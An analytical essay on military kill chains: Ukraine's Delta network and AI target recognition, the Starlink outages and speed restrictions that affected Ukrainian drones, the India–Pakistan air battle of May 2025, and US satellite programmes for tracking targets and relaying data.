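Permission to see data and approve attacks matters as much as equipment. Delta runs in a web browser once it has checked each user's identity and access rights. American classified networks, such as the Joint Fires Network, can shut out crews or allies who need the data. Ukrainian commanders also let the officer responsible for an area approve attacks there, so targets don't have to be sent to a distant headquarters for approval.

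Some Ukrainian drones never connect to Delta, according to Andreasen, and CSIS found Kropyva only partly joined to it. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, therefore exaggerated when he told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta "fully integrates every single drone, every sensor and every shooting platform". The army held on to paper maps for years, and Delta became its common system only in 2025, about a decade after the volunteers began. Ukraine's task was also narrower than the Pentagon's, since its network serves one country along one front, mostly against slow or stationary targets.

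Many soldiers use cheap personal or donated phones, which an enemy can hack or capture. Delta's developers built a protected area for military applications on these phones. Headquarters can erase this area remotely, but soldiers did not have to install it when CSIS wrote about it.

### What people still decide

Ukraine's defence ministry says that the Avengers program finds 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. The ministry does not give the number of false alarms, which determines how much of reviewers' time the program wastes. According to CSIS, military personnel were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to Delta every month, or about 14 a minute. No headquarters could check so many, so the system depends on thousands of soldiers each classifying a few objects correctly.

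Because each marker is linked to a named source, a strike crew can check the label by opening the image or asking the observer whether the vehicle is still there. The officers on the *Vincennes* had no such way to question a wrong label.

According to Andreasen, systems that search for, select and attack targets entirely by themselves remain uncommon in Ukraine. This matches the headline of Nover's 2025 interview with Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. The ministry is now adding a chatbot called SPECTR, which uses Delta's data to answer questions. Commanders will test it for planning attacks.

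### Drones that finish the attack alone

The pilot's role changes most in the last seconds of the attack. A drone often loses its radio link as it dives, because the ground blocks the signal or a jammer near the target interferes with it. With "pixel lock", the pilot marks the target on the video while the link still works. Software on the drone then finds the same patch in each new frame and steers towards it, whether or not the pilot is still connected.

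Bondar, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, says that drones with AI guidance often need only one or two attempts per target, compared with eight or nine without it. If those are average numbers of drones per hit, the success rate rises from about 12 per cent to between 50 and 100 per cent. Andreasen, however, found that experienced pilots often prefer to fly the final approach by hand because they hit more often that way. They can correct the aim point and see when the software has locked onto the wrong thing. Both accounts may be right, since many pilots are inexperienced and even a skilled pilot can't steer a drone after losing the link.

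A person still chooses the target, but cannot call off the attack if the link fails. A drone flying at 100 km/h that locks on from a kilometre away takes 36 seconds to arrive. If the link fails at lock-on, nobody can stop the attack when a civilian car pulls up or when the lock slips from a truck to the house behind it. In the second case the drone attacks something that no person selected, although its designers never meant it to choose targets.

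### The outage of July 2025

At 10:41 p.m. on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, who leads Ukraine's drone forces, reported that Starlink had failed along the whole front. Service returned at about 1:05 a.m. During the outage, crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used attack drones for reconnaissance, according to *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025), a Reuters report published by Arab News. One drone commander said his unit postponed several operations.

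*Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reported that SpaceX blamed the Starlink outage on a failure of the internal software that runs the core of its network, not on enemy action. The outage was worldwide, so a unit could not get round it by borrowing a neighbour's dish. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that collects video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". He wanted local networks that would work without it. Delta's servers are abroad, safe from Russian missiles, but a command post with no connection cannot reach them.

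### Cutting off the Russians

Russian troops also had Starlink terminals, which middlemen bought in other countries and registered under false owners. At the end of 2025 Russian units began fitting them to attack drones, which let pilots steer the drones by live video far behind the Ukrainian front. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the reach of these drones at up to 80 km, while The Insider's *No connection* (2026) cites Russian videos of strikes at 50 to 250 km. On 27 January 2026 one of these drones reportedly hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

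Within days, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX disconnected terminals that moved too fast. The limit was reportedly between 72 and 90 km/h. On 2 February the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist that would allow only registered terminals to work in Ukraine. Soldiers would register theirs through Delta. Soon afterwards he said that Russian terminals "have already been blocked", according to The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* (2026).

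Russian military bloggers complained that command posts had lost their video. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, stopped posting films of strikes deep behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that the block was weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply routes.

The block's effect on the ground war is harder to establish. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any of the next seven days. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so the count on 1 February was unusually high and the following week was close to normal. Ukrainian troops retook over 200 square kilometres in less than a week by one calculation and 49 by a more cautious one. NATO officials attributed the gains to the block, though Ukraine had also moved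 large forces into the area.

The Russians turned to Chinese-made civilian radios, field telephones, fibre-optic cable and chains of Wi-Fi relays. They also tried Yamal, a Russian service whose satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's. Users complained that its big dishes lost the signal in wind or snow and gave away the users' positions. Other Russians paid or blackmailed Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals for them. Ukrainian hackers responded by setting up a fake registration service, which they said gave them the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals.

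### The same limit turned on Ukraine

The February speed limit applied to everyone, so Ukraine's forces needed accounts that were exempt from it. These accounts use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which adds security but can send its data through the same satellites. The exemption stopped working on the night of 13–14 October 2026.

A soldier quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) said his unit at first blamed the weather for trouble with its Starshield terminal, because an ordinary Starlink terminal still worked. His unit warned others in time to keep their drones on the ground, but units elsewhere lost drones worth millions of dollars, according to the same account.

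Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the speed above which connections failed also changed, from about 160 km/h at first to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day, before rising again. Troops told NV that drones flying at 110 to 120 km/h near Huliaipole lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time (*Ukrainian troops cancel drone missions after Starlink restrictions*, 2026). At those speeds a drone travels between 300 and 670 metres with nobody in control. Slowing down would have kept the link but made the drone easier to shoot down. Interceptor drones could not slow down, because they must fly faster than the Russian drones they chase.

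A speed limit does not affect a stationary dish on the roof of a command post, so officers could presumably still open Delta. The whole network had gone down for two and a half hours in July 2025, but in October 2026 it stayed up while the link to the fastest drones failed for ten days.

On 24 October the defence ministry reported stable connections above 400 km/h, according to *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (Blann and Morton, 2026). But President Volodymyr Zelensky later said that limits remained "along the entire front line", according to TechRadar's *No Starlink, no problem*, so the relief was partial or brief.

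Nobody has established who gave the order. Reuters traced it to the White House, while The Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, gave it himself, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). President Trump denied making the decision. Musk said that SpaceX had throttled Starlink, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026), but he maintained that only the US government could restrict Starshield. A unit can respond to a Russian jammer by locating and bombing it, but Kyiv did not know whom to persuade to reverse the order.

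### Shells that lost their way

Even if a perfect network sends a target to the right gun within a minute, the shell can still miss. The American Excalibur, a 155 mm artillery shell, steers by GPS. GPS signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter near the target can jam them. The shell then relies on its motion sensors, whose small errors build up during the flight.

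Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told a US House subcommittee in March 2024 that the Excalibur shell hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6 per cent after six weeks. In May 2024 The Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported a slower decline, to below 10 per cent over months, and said Ukraine had stopped using the shell in 2023. A crew needs on average 1.4 shells for each hit at a 70 per cent success rate but about 17 at 6 per cent, and ordinary shells are far cheaper.

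Jamming also corrupts targeting data at the start of the chain. A reconnaissance drone calculates a target's coordinates from its own position. If false navigation signals shift the drone's calculated position by 300 metres, the target's coordinates will also be wrong by 300 metres. Delta then passes on the wrong coordinates with a clear photograph of the target.

### Finding another way through

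When the October limits began, a drone battalion of the 59th Brigade told Militarnyi (*Restrictions on Starlink*, 2026) that it had known "sooner or later this day would come" and that some of its systems did not need Starlink. Drones can use ordinary radio, with a second drone circling higher up to relay the signal. According to Delo.ua, a Ukrainian officer told The Times that the military had used its own links and relay drones to attack the bridge between Russia and Crimea. Russian sources claim that some long-range drones carry an Israeli-designed terminal that uses other companies' satellites, but neither Kyiv nor the manufacturer has confirmed this.

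These substitutes are much weaker. Iryna Terekh, a director of the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point, estimated that her company's workaround had 15 to 20 per cent of Starshield's capability, cost more and was harder to expand. That may be enough for one carefully planned raid, but not for thousands of crews flying every day. Ukraine's NATO allies want satellite networks that they control, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026).

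### How much a second chain helps

*Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* favours kill webs because they provide parallel paths from sensor to weapon. Simple arithmetic shows how much a second path helps and when it doesn't.

Suppose a strike needs five links: the drone's radio, a satellite service, a server, a command post's computer and the radio to the gun. If each works 95 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five work together 0.95⁵ of the time, or 77.4 per cent. With a second, completely separate chain, the strike fails only if both chains fail, so the chance of success rises to 1 − (1 − 0.774)², or 95 per cent.

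If both chains use the same satellite service, each has four other links of its own. All four work together 81.5 per cent of the time (0.95⁴), and at least one of the two sets works 96.6 per cent of the time. The satellite service must work as well, so at least one complete chain works about 92 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.966).

| Number of chains | Fully separate | Sharing one satellite service |
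|---|---|---|
| One | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Two | 94.9% | 91.7% |
| Three | 98.8% | 94.4% |

With a shared service, no number of extra chains can raise the figure above 95 per cent.

On these numbers, Starlink's popularity at the front is reasonable, because sharing one service seems to lose little and can even be the better choice. An outage of two and a half hours is 0.03 per cent of a year. If the shared service works more than about 98.3 per cent of the time, two chains that rely on it do better on average than two chains with separate services that each work 95 per cent of the time.

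The average does not show how many units are cut off at the same time. If 1,000 units each have two separate chains, about 50 will be cut off at any moment, and their neighbours can cover for them. But when a service that all 1,000 share goes down, they are all cut off at once.

Jamming makes matters worse because it can cause chains that share no equipment to fail at the same time. A jammer can block several kinds of radio link in the same valley at once, along with the satellite navigation that drones and shells use. Suppose the enemy jams a sector one-fifth of the time, and each chain works 90 per cent of the time without jamming and 27 per cent of the time under it. One chain still works 77 per cent of the time on average, as before. But at least one of two chains now works only 89 per cent of the time, instead of the 95 per cent expected if they failed independently. While the jammer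 is on, that figure is 47 per cent.

The enemy chooses when to jam, most likely during an assault, when the defenders need their guns most. If jamming disables a unit's two radios, a third would probably fail too. A field telephone or a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable takes longer to set up and has a shorter reach, and shellfire or a passing vehicle can cut the line. But jamming doesn't affect signals sent through a cable, so these links have a good chance of working when the radios do not.

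## The India–Pakistan air battle of May 2025 and the claim that data beats weapons

Supporters of networked kill chains argue that a force with ordinary aircraft and good shared data can defeat one with better aircraft and poor links. Their main recent example is the night of 6–7 May 2025, when Pakistani forces shot down several Indian aircraft, including a French-made Rafale, a type that no enemy had shot down before.

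### The case for data

The best-known advocate is Christian Brose, a former staff director of the US Senate Armed Services Committee, who wrote *The Kill Chain* (2020). In an interview (Clark 2020), Brose said that what mattered was the ability to understand a situation, decide quickly and act, "not the particular platforms or the pieces of the systems". He was willing to believe that the best network might consist entirely of old equipment used in new ways.

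A fighter's speed, jammers and missiles help only if the pilot knows where the enemy is. A pilot in an inferior aircraft who receives the enemy's position from someone else can choose when to fire, while the pilot of the better aircraft may not know that a fight has begun.

Brose had a commercial interest in the argument because by 2020 he worked for Anduril, which later built a prototype of the US Army's new network. He also wanted large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, so he was not proposing that data replace weapons.

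Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, uses similar language. *Admiral Paparo's April 2026 Posture Statement* (Laird, 2026) quotes him on the need to "observe, orient, decide, act, assess, and adapt faster than the adversary".

Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, suggested in *The Biggest News from India-Pakistan Air Battle* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that Pakistan's kill chain may have mattered more in the battle than its fighters. The Aviationist (2025) concluded that a coherent, well-rehearsed network can make up for inferior or fewer aircraft. Ali (2026), writing in Pakistan, credited the victory to a faster kill chain and the disruption of India's.

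### An hour in the dark

Militants killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it called terrorist camps. The Indian Army struck seven of them and the air force struck the two deeper inside Pakistan, according to The Week's *Indian pilots deliberately exposed themselves to PAF jets during Op Sindoor* (2026). India did not attack Pakistan's radars or missile batteries beforehand.

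*How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025) describes the air battle using accounts from anonymous officials on both sides. The head of Pakistan's air force, Air Chief Marshal Zaheer Sidhu, had been sleeping beside the operations room for days. When dozens of Indian aircraft appeared on its screen, he sent up Chinese-made J-10C fighters and told his staff to target Rafales.

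Experts estimate that about 110 aircraft fought for an hour. Pakistani officials counted some 70 Indian aircraft, which would leave Pakistan with about 40. The two air forces stayed in their own airspace and fired at each other across the border. Pakistan's J-10Cs carried the PL-15, a Chinese radar-guided missile. Pakistani officials said the missile that hit the Rafale came from about 200 km away, and Indian officials said it came from even farther.

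Pakistan had used its own data link, Data Link 17, to connect its Chinese equipment to other sensors, including the Erieye, a Swedish radar carried on converted Saab 2000 airliners. Pakistani officials described an electronic attack on Indian sensors and communications. Indian officials denied that it had blinded the Rafales, but acknowledged that Pakistan appeared to have disrupted the Sukhois, India's Russian-designed fighters.

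### How a fighter can fire with its radar off

A fighter that switches on its radar risks revealing itself, because the target may carry a receiver that detects the pulses. It can avoid this by using another aircraft's track, much as an American warship can fire on remote data:

1. The Erieye, flying well behind the border, detects an Indian fighter and tracks it.
2. The data link carries the track to a J-10C nearer the border, which has its own radar off.
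3. The J-10C's computer predicts where the target will be and launches a missile towards that point.
4. The missile steers by its motion sensors and receives corrections by radio, either from the J-10C or directly from the Erieye.
5. Near the target, the missile switches on its own small radar and homes in.

The Indian pilot may detect the Erieye's pulses throughout, but an early-warning radar scans constantly, so the pilot cannot tell from them that anyone has fired. The first clear warning comes from the missile's own radar.

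A simplified example shows how much the warning matters. Suppose a missile flies at a steady 1,000 metres per second and its target at 300, so the target covers 30 per cent of the distance that the missile does. The maximum launch range is then 30 per cent longer than the distance the missile can fly if the target flies straight towards the launcher, and 30 per cent shorter if it turns away at once.

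| What the target does | Missile that can fly 200 km | Missile that can fly 150 km |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches, unaware of the launch | 260 km | 195 km |
| Keeps its distance, unaware of the launch | 200 km | 150 km |
| Turns away at launch | 140 km | 105 km |

At 180 km, neither missile can catch a pilot who turns away at launch, so a hit depends on the pilot getting no warning. At 120 km, only the longer-range missile can catch a pilot who does this, so the outcome depends on the quality of the missile. Real missiles slow down after their motors burn out, so a late turn can sometimes defeat a long-range shot too.

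If the missile's radar turns on 20 km from the target, the pilot has about 20 seconds to react. *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*, an Australian study from the Air and Space Power Centre, estimates that the Rafale had less than a minute of warning before it was hit.

However, the J-10Cs may not have fired this way. The Wire's *Pakistan Had Tactical Victory on First Night of Op Sindoor*, which summarises a study by the Swiss research institute CHPM, presents the silent launches as fact. Shah and Patel attribute them only to unnamed experts. Quwa's *How the AWACS-Guided BVR Narrative Was Built*, by a specialist in Pakistani defence, says the idea that the Erieye guided the missiles came from a Chinese trade paper, which on 12 May described in abstract terms a weapon that one unit launches and another guides.

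Dahm turned that description into a possible sequence of events, qualified with words like "maybe" and "probably". The Diplomat's *The 100-hour War* (2025) then named a Chinese data link that Pakistan had likely used. Later writers repeated both suggestions without the qualifications, so the number of accounts that agree is poor evidence that the story is true.

The testimony closest to the battle, from a senior Pakistani pilot, contradicts the story. The pilot told the journalist Alan Warnes, whom Quwa quotes, that "my radar is then locked onto the target" and sends corrections to the missile until the missile's own radar takes over. Pakistan claims to have fired from 160 to 190 km, and Quwa puts the range of the J-10C's radar at about 200 km, so the fighters could have guided the missiles themselves. The data link would still have helped by showing pilots where to look and which target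 to take, but that is less remarkable than a silent launch. A locked-on radar might also have given Indian pilots more warning.

### What each side lost

The number of Indian aircraft Pakistan claims to have shot down has grown. It first claimed five, including one drone. By mid-May it claimed six, though accounts differ on whether that included a drone, and Ali now gives seven. India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, discussed the initial losses at the end of May, but India has not acknowledged losing a Rafale.

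The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reviews the early evidence, including a Washington Post investigation of photographs and video of wreckage. RUSI's *Key Questions about the India-Pakistan Aerial Clashes*, by the air power analyst Justin Bronk, draws on wreckage and conversations with officials in several countries.

| Evidence | Indian aircraft lost |
|---|---|
| Washington Post, as reported by the Stimson Center | Three crash sites, with a Rafale and a Mirage 2000 identified |
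| CHPM, as reported by The Wire | A Rafale, a Mirage 2000, and either a MiG-29 or a Su-30 |
| RUSI | A Rafale, a MiG-29, and one or two more, probably including a Su-30 |
| Head of the French air force, as reported by Shah and Patel | A Rafale and two others, including a Sukhoi |

Three losses are therefore well supported, and the Stimson Center found evidence for up to four. It is less clear what hit each aircraft. US officials credited J-10Cs with at least two, Pakistan attributed one of its six claimed kills to surface-to-air missiles, and other accounts attribute more to such missiles. If a ground battery shot down an aircraft using its own radar, that loss would not be evidence that links between aircraft are valuable.

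India says it also shot down Pakistani aircraft, which the Stimson Center calls plausible but unsupported. *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, Theatrum Belli's French account of the Swiss study, reports one such claim, that an S-400, a Russian-made long-range air-defence system, destroyed an Erieye aircraft nearly 300 km away. A ground radar can detect an aircraft at that distance if the aircraft is above about 4,700 metres, so the curve of the Earth does not rule the claim out. Theatrum Belli warns that nobody can independently verify either side's claimed shootdowns.

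### Explanations that do not need a better network

Indian officials told Shah and Patel that the main cause was a mistake about the PL-15 missile's range. Rafale pilots believed it could reach only about 150 km, the usual published figure for the export version, and thought they were out of range.

This was an information failure, as advocates of data could argue, but a data link would not have corrected it. Even if India had tracked every J-10C perfectly, each cockpit display would still have shown the same false safe distance. A hit from 200 km also does not prove that the missile was much better than advertised. In the simplified example, a missile with a 150 km range can hit an approaching aircraft from 195 km.

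India's restraint may also help explain its losses. An Indian defence attaché said that India lost aircraft "only because of the constraint given by the political leadership" not to attack Pakistani military sites and air defences. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, thinks that concern about escalation shaped the first strikes, but notes that there is no direct evidence of such an order and that senior commanders deny political interference. The armed forces may have set the limits themselves.

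Attacking missile batteries would not have stopped J-10Cs from firing air-to-air missiles, but attacking ground radars might have reduced the Pakistani pilots' view of the battle. India's restraint therefore explains the losses best if ground radars or surface-to-air missiles played a large part in them.

Pakistan also had surprise on its side because, according to the Swiss study, Indian crews did not expect it to fire at aircraft deep inside Indian airspace. Tom Cooper and colleagues, in a book Ladwig cites, conclude that Pakistan failed to intercept the first strike formations and attacked Indian fighters on patrol instead. Pakistan's network helped it win the air battle but did not stop India from hitting all nine of its targets that night.

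The remaining explanation is missile quality. India had bought the European Meteor missile for its Rafales. Modern War Institute notes that some analysts rate the Meteor above the PL-15, partly because its engine leaves a fleeing aircraft less chance of escape. But Dahm found no sign of a Meteor in reports of the wreckage. The lost Rafale may have fired its Meteors or never carried any. If it had none, the supposedly inferior J-10C had the better missile for that fight, and the battle did not test ordinary aircraft against superior ones.

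There is little sign that the PL-15 was unusually deadly. People in India recovered several unexploded PL-15s, which RUSI takes as evidence that Pakistan fired many at long range and only a small share hit.

The best evidence for the data argument comes from Indian officials, who said they were trying to build a similar network but that buying aircraft from many countries made it harder to connect them. This supports the modest conclusion that Pakistan's links probably helped its pilots find targets and coordinate their attacks, and that the mistake about range put Indian aircraft where a long shot could reach them.

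### India's air defences and its strikes of 10 May

India quickly responded to its losses by attacking the sensors that supplied Pakistan's data. On 8 and 9 May it attacked air-defence radars with Harop and Harpy drones, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. The Wire reports that the drones disabled at least two early-warning radars.

Before dawn on 10 May, Indian fighters fired cruise missiles from Indian airspace at military sites up to 200 km inside Pakistan. A second wave followed at about 10 a.m. The targets included runways at Sargodha, an F-16 maintenance hangar at Jacobabad and a hangar at Bholari that housed Erieye aircraft. Officials from both countries told Shah and Patel that India had hit a surveillance plane in a hangar, and that the supersonic BrahMos missile had repeatedly got through Pakistan's defences.

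Satellite images are consistent with damage to runways and hangars at several bases. The Swiss study concludes that India had won "clear air superiority" over much of Pakistan. That seems too strong, because the Stimson Center found no evidence that any crewed aircraft crossed the border, even on the last day. India showed that its missiles could reach Pakistani bases, but not that its pilots could fly over them safely.

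These strikes are hard to explain if data alone decided the first night. Three days later, the same Pakistani air force, with much of the same network, could not protect its airfields. Supporters of the data explanation can reply that India had damaged the network's radars first, but India also needed fast, long-range missiles to exploit that damage. Deccan Herald's *IAF got air superiority over Pakistan during Operation Sindoor* quotes the Swiss study as calling missiles with ranges of 250 to 600 km the "spearhead" of both air forces' operations.

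India also had a good network on the ground. The air force's command system and the Army's Akashteer combined reports from cameras, electronic listening posts, civilians and a few radars switched on briefly. Pakistan sent waves of drones partly to make Indian radars switch on and reveal their positions. India kept most of its radars off, which made them harder to find.

Layton (2025) gives India's estimate that it engaged about 600 drones, using some 1,000 anti-aircraft guns and many short-range missiles coordinated through Akashteer. The Swiss study puts the total launched at more than 1,000. Most of the drones were basic, so stopping them was a modest test of India's air defences. Yet Pakistan caused almost no visible damage to Indian bases after 7 May, though Indian officials acknowledged some damage at four installations.

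Many of the guns were old weapons that India had upgraded, so its air defences fit Brose's idea of using old equipment in new ways better than Pakistan's new fighters and missiles do. India had also linked its ground defences well and its mixed fleet of aircraft less well, so it is misleading to call it the side with poor links.

### Evidence that would separate data from weapons

Bronk writes in a RUSI commentary that nobody outside the two governments knows how many missiles Pakistan fired, from which aircraft and at what distances. He also says it is unclear whether Indian pilots received warnings, whether they tried to evade, and whether their jammers had current information on Chinese radars.

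If the missiles mostly hit aircraft that were flying straight because the pilots had no warning, the hits would mainly be due to good data or surprise. Bronk points out that even very old missiles can hit modern aircraft in those conditions. The missiles' own performance would explain more of the result if the aircraft they hit were already turning away correctly. Intact BrahMos missiles found on the ground suggest that a pilot dropped them to manoeuvre, so at least one Indian pilot probably did have a warning.

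Recordings from the J-10Cs would show whether their radars were on at launch. If launches with the radar off hit more often than launches with it on, using the same missile from the same distance, that would be evidence for the value of the link. But the battle was probably too small to settle the question. Suppose Pakistan fired ten missiles with the radar off and ten with it on, and three of the first group hit but only one of the second. If both methods were equally good, four hits would still split at least that unevenly 58 per cent of the time.

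An exercise could provide better evidence. The same pilots could fight simulated battles with the data link on and off, and with longer- and shorter-range missiles, in all four combinations. Neither side should know the other's missile range in advance, or the exercise would leave out the mistake that Indian officials consider most important. Brose has called for annual competitions that measure results such as the time needed to complete a kill chain. These competitions would help settle the argument if the organisers changed one factor at a time.

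Data and weapons may still not each account for a fixed percentage of the result. In the example of the missile launched from 180 km at an aircraft that keeps its distance, a hit requires both the longer-range missile and an unaware target.

### More targets than missiles

Ammunition limits what even an excellent network can achieve. A force that has 4,000 long-range missiles and fires two at each target can attack 2,000 targets. At 1,000 targets a day, the rate Admiral Aquilino wanted from the Joint Fires Network, the missiles would last two days. At the 5,000 a day that US Army officials thought AI might allow, they would last less than ten hours.

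Better data can also make a stock of missiles last longer. If a quarter of those 2,000 targets are decoys, the force wastes 1,000 missiles. Software that recognises the decoys would save those missiles for real targets. So when missiles are scarce, identifying targets correctly and confirming which ones are already destroyed helps more than finding additional ones.

In his April 2026 statement to Congress, Paparo discussed this problem as well as faster decisions. "Current production timelines are misaligned with operational expenditures and the threats we face", he wrote, as quoted by Laird. He asked for more torpedoes, anti-ship missiles, Tomahawks and other long-range strike missiles, and more SM-3 and SM-6 interceptors. A shortage of SM-6s would limit how often Navy ships could fire at targets beyond their horizon.

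The war against Iran was still under way when Paparo made his statement, and Laird writes that it was using munitions fast enough to strain American industry. Paparo also wanted a "cheaper defensive kill" against cheap drones, since an interceptor can cost far more than the drone it stops. India's old guns are one answer, because a network can direct them to a drone and their shells cost little. But their range is short, so India needed about a thousand of them.

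## Satellites that find and relay targets, and plans to attack them

Pakistan's Erieye aircraft could watch Indian fighters from a few hundred kilometres behind the border, but in a war over Taiwan, an American radar aircraft close enough to watch Chinese ships would be within reach of Chinese missiles. Satellites pass over the same water every day. Some find and track ships, vehicles or aircraft, and others relay the tracks to weapons thousands of kilometres away. The United States and China are both building such systems, and each plans to attack the other's.

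### Tracking moving targets from orbit

A satellite 500 km up travels at about 7.6 km per second and crosses the sky from horizon to horizon in 12 minutes at most. A photograph from it shows where a ship is at one moment. Tracking the ship requires many satellites, because another has to arrive before the ship has gone far.

Moving-target radar separates moving objects from the ground or sea behind them. One method uses two antennas, one behind the other along the satellite's path. The second antenna reaches the first one's position a moment later and receives echoes from the same scene. A building returns the same echo both times, but a moving truck's echo changes slightly, so a computer can subtract one set of echoes from the other to remove the building and leave the truck.

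Distance is the main problem, because the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of the range. A satellite 600 km from a truck receives an echo 81 times weaker than an aircraft with the same radar would receive from 200 km. Low orbits limit this loss, but each satellite can then watch less of the Earth. If each satellite covered a circle with a radius of 1,000 km, watching the whole Earth at once would take at least 162 satellites, and more in practice because the circles would have to overlap.

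The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, has the largest government fleet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* puts it at nearly 200 satellites, all launched since 2024. The fleet's 15th dedicated launch was on 22 November 2026, and the agency did not disclose how many satellites were on board (Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX sends classified US spy satellites to orbit in early-morning launch*).

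Some of these satellites carry cameras or communications equipment, so not all of them should be counted as target trackers. In August 2025 Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt of the US Space Force seemed to announce that satellites for tracking ground targets would launch within a year. The service then clarified that the satellites could "enable" such tracking but "were built primarily for other missions", according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force, IC prep to launch more sats*. The NRO has used prototypes to track moving ground targets in exercises, but has not published how often they lost a target or confused one vehicle with another.

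Burt also said that each regional command would get a share of satellite time and send its requests directly from computer to computer, according to Defense Daily's *GMTI Satellites to Launch in Next Year, Preceding AMTI for Space Force*. The Space Force was learning how to send sensor data straight to a cockpit. Under this arrangement, how the Joint Staff divides satellite time becomes an important human decision, because a command that has used up its share may never find its target.

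Aircraft are harder to track than ships because they are smaller and faster. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX $4.16 billion for satellites that track aircraft, and Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* projects a working constellation by 2028. Three more awards, worth $615 million, went to other companies for different sensing methods. The command told Defense Daily that the first prototypes launched in September (*SB-AMTI Gets $6 Billion Less in Senate Bill Than Envisioned by DAF*). Officials refuse to say how many. Colonel Ryan Frazier, who runs the programme, said the prototypes would not cover the globe and would mainly supply data for improving the software (*Space Force's first SB-AMTI launch*, The Vanguard USA, 2026).

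Another general said the tracks would go to the services' fire-control units, but no published test shows that a track from these satellites is accurate enough to guide a missile. The satellites also don't replace everything done by the AWACS, the Air Force's ageing radar aircraft. Its crew directs fighters and keeps them out of one another's way, and in 2025 it was still unclear who would do this when the radar was in orbit.

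The Pentagon requested more than $8 billion in fiscal 2027 for satellites that track moving targets, according to ISS Tracker's *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit*. A Senate bill gave the aircraft-tracking programme $6 billion less than the Air Force's leaders had hoped for.

### Relaying the track to a weapon

Link 16 works only between radios with a clear line of sight to each other, so a ship cannot use it to reach a fighter far over the horizon. A radio on a satellite 1,000 km up has line of sight to everything within about 3,400 km of the point directly below it. In November 2023 the Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the Space Force, made the first Link 16 connection to and from space, using satellites from its demonstration batch. The test did not involve guiding a weapon.

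The agency is now launching its first operational batch, Tranche 1, which is to have 126 relay satellites and 28 that track missiles. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX launches 21 SDA Tranche 1 data relay satellites* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of the globe should have at least two relay satellites in view at any time. Each relay satellite carries Link 16 and a radio link to ground stations, and passes data to other satellites by laser.

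Suppose a satellite over the Philippine Sea detects a warship and a bomber is 10,000 km away. Light covers that distance in 33 milliseconds. Even after several hops between satellites, the data would arrive in well under a second, so nearly all the delay would come from processing the image, identifying the ship and getting approval to attack it.

The lasers have been the hardest part to get working. A beam that spreads by 15 millionths of a radian is only 75 metres wide after 5,000 km, and each satellite has to keep its beam on another while both travel at over 7 km per second. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Says SDA Meeting Minimum Viable Product, But GAO Notes Problems* reports that GAO checked four contractors' laser terminals in the demonstration batch against eight standards. Four of the 32 results met the standard, three of them from SpaceX. GAO (2025) recommended that the Pentagon prove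 the technology before investing further, but the launches went ahead.

Tranche 1 was also delayed. The agency launched 42 satellites in September and October 2025, then paused to fix faults it had found in them. In March 2026 its director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, said that the satellites had not yet formed a laser network and that the work was about three months late, according to Breaking Defense's *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use* (2026). After the next launch, in July, Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) still described the laser mesh as "dark and unproven". In August, Jewett's *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (2026) reported that checks on the July satellites had gone faster.

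A launch on 10 October brought the number of relay satellites to 84, two-thirds of those planned, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. The Space Development Agency still expects Tranche 1 to enter service in 2027. There appears to be no public confirmation that the whole laser network works. Without the network, a satellite can pass on a track only when a ground station is in view.

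Each batch of satellites also needs replacing roughly five years after launch, according to GAO's *Space Development Agency Should Be More Realistic and Transparent About Risks* (2026). ExecutiveGov gives an average price of $14 million for a relay satellite. At that price, if the Space Development Agency keeps 300 in orbit, it has to spend $840 million a year on 60 replacements, not counting the rockets to launch them.

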